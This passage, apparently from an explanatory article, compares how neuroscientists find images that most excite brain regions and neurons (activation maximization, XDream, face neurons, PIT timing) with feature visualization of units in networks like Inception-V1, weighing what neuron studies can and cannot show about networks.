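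For one person, an existing method that chose regions by their activation found a region for nearly every concept, but 73% of these regions failed the test. For example, a region that appeared to respond to surfing responded about as strongly to related pictures without surfing, probably because it was responding to the water, the people or their poses. When Golbari and colleagues instead chose regions by their specificity and named no region when the evidence was poor, the failure rate fell to 23%.

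The 73% is partly due to a strict test. Part of a voxel's score compares its average response to the concept with its average response to the ten most effective of roughly 90 related pictures. If responses to the related pictures follow a bell curve, those ten will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A voxel could therefore respond noticeably more to surfing than to most related pictures and still fail, so the exact failure rate depends on the standard. Most of the responses were also predicted, not recorded, although the new method did better on real recordings too.

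The design would also work well for network units, because an image editor could remove the fur from photographs of dogs and leave everything else nearly the same.

### How far neurons can support claims about networks

The main advantage of studying neurons is that researchers can compare a synthetic image with decades of independent evidence, including responses to many kinds of photographs, the location of face patches, and experiments that stimulated neurons directly. Sharma and colleagues cite studies in which stimulating face neurons affected how monkeys saw other objects as well as faces. Such experiments provide evidence about how the rest of the brain uses these neurons, which no preferred image can show.

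Synthetic images for V1 and for the human face area broadly agree with what neuroscientists expected. The images for monkeys' face neurons mostly don't look like faces to people, but this may be because the label "face neurons" is too narrow, rather than the images being wrong. Neuroscientists chose that label after testing the cells on a limited set of pictures, and the experiments with illusory faces also suggest that it is too narrow. If so, activation maximization revealed that these neurons respond to more than faces, which was easy to miss with ordinary photographs.

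Neurons differ from network units in several ways that limit what this implies for networks. A unit in Inception-V1 responds to the same image with the same activation every time, while a neuron's firing rate varies from one showing to the next and changes within a fraction of a second. Wang and Ponce found that neurons in PIT fired more to texture images between 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, but more to object images from about 110 milliseconds. The best image therefore depends partly on when researchers count the spikes. *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, an article in The Transmitter, describes a similar change in face neurons. Their early responses help to detect a face, and their later responses help to tell faces apart.

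The searches also differ in which images they can produce. Activation maximization on a network can change every pixel, while XDream can show only what its generator produces. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that this generator can make images unlike any object, but it still can't make anywhere near every possible grid of pixels. These experiments therefore don't show whether neurons are as sensitive to static as network units are.

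Artificial networks also have an advantage, because researchers can read every weight, as they did for the curve detectors. Bardon and colleagues had no such wiring diagram for the neuron that fired 64 spikes per second. They could show that a strange image drove it more strongly than a face, but not which connections caused the difference.
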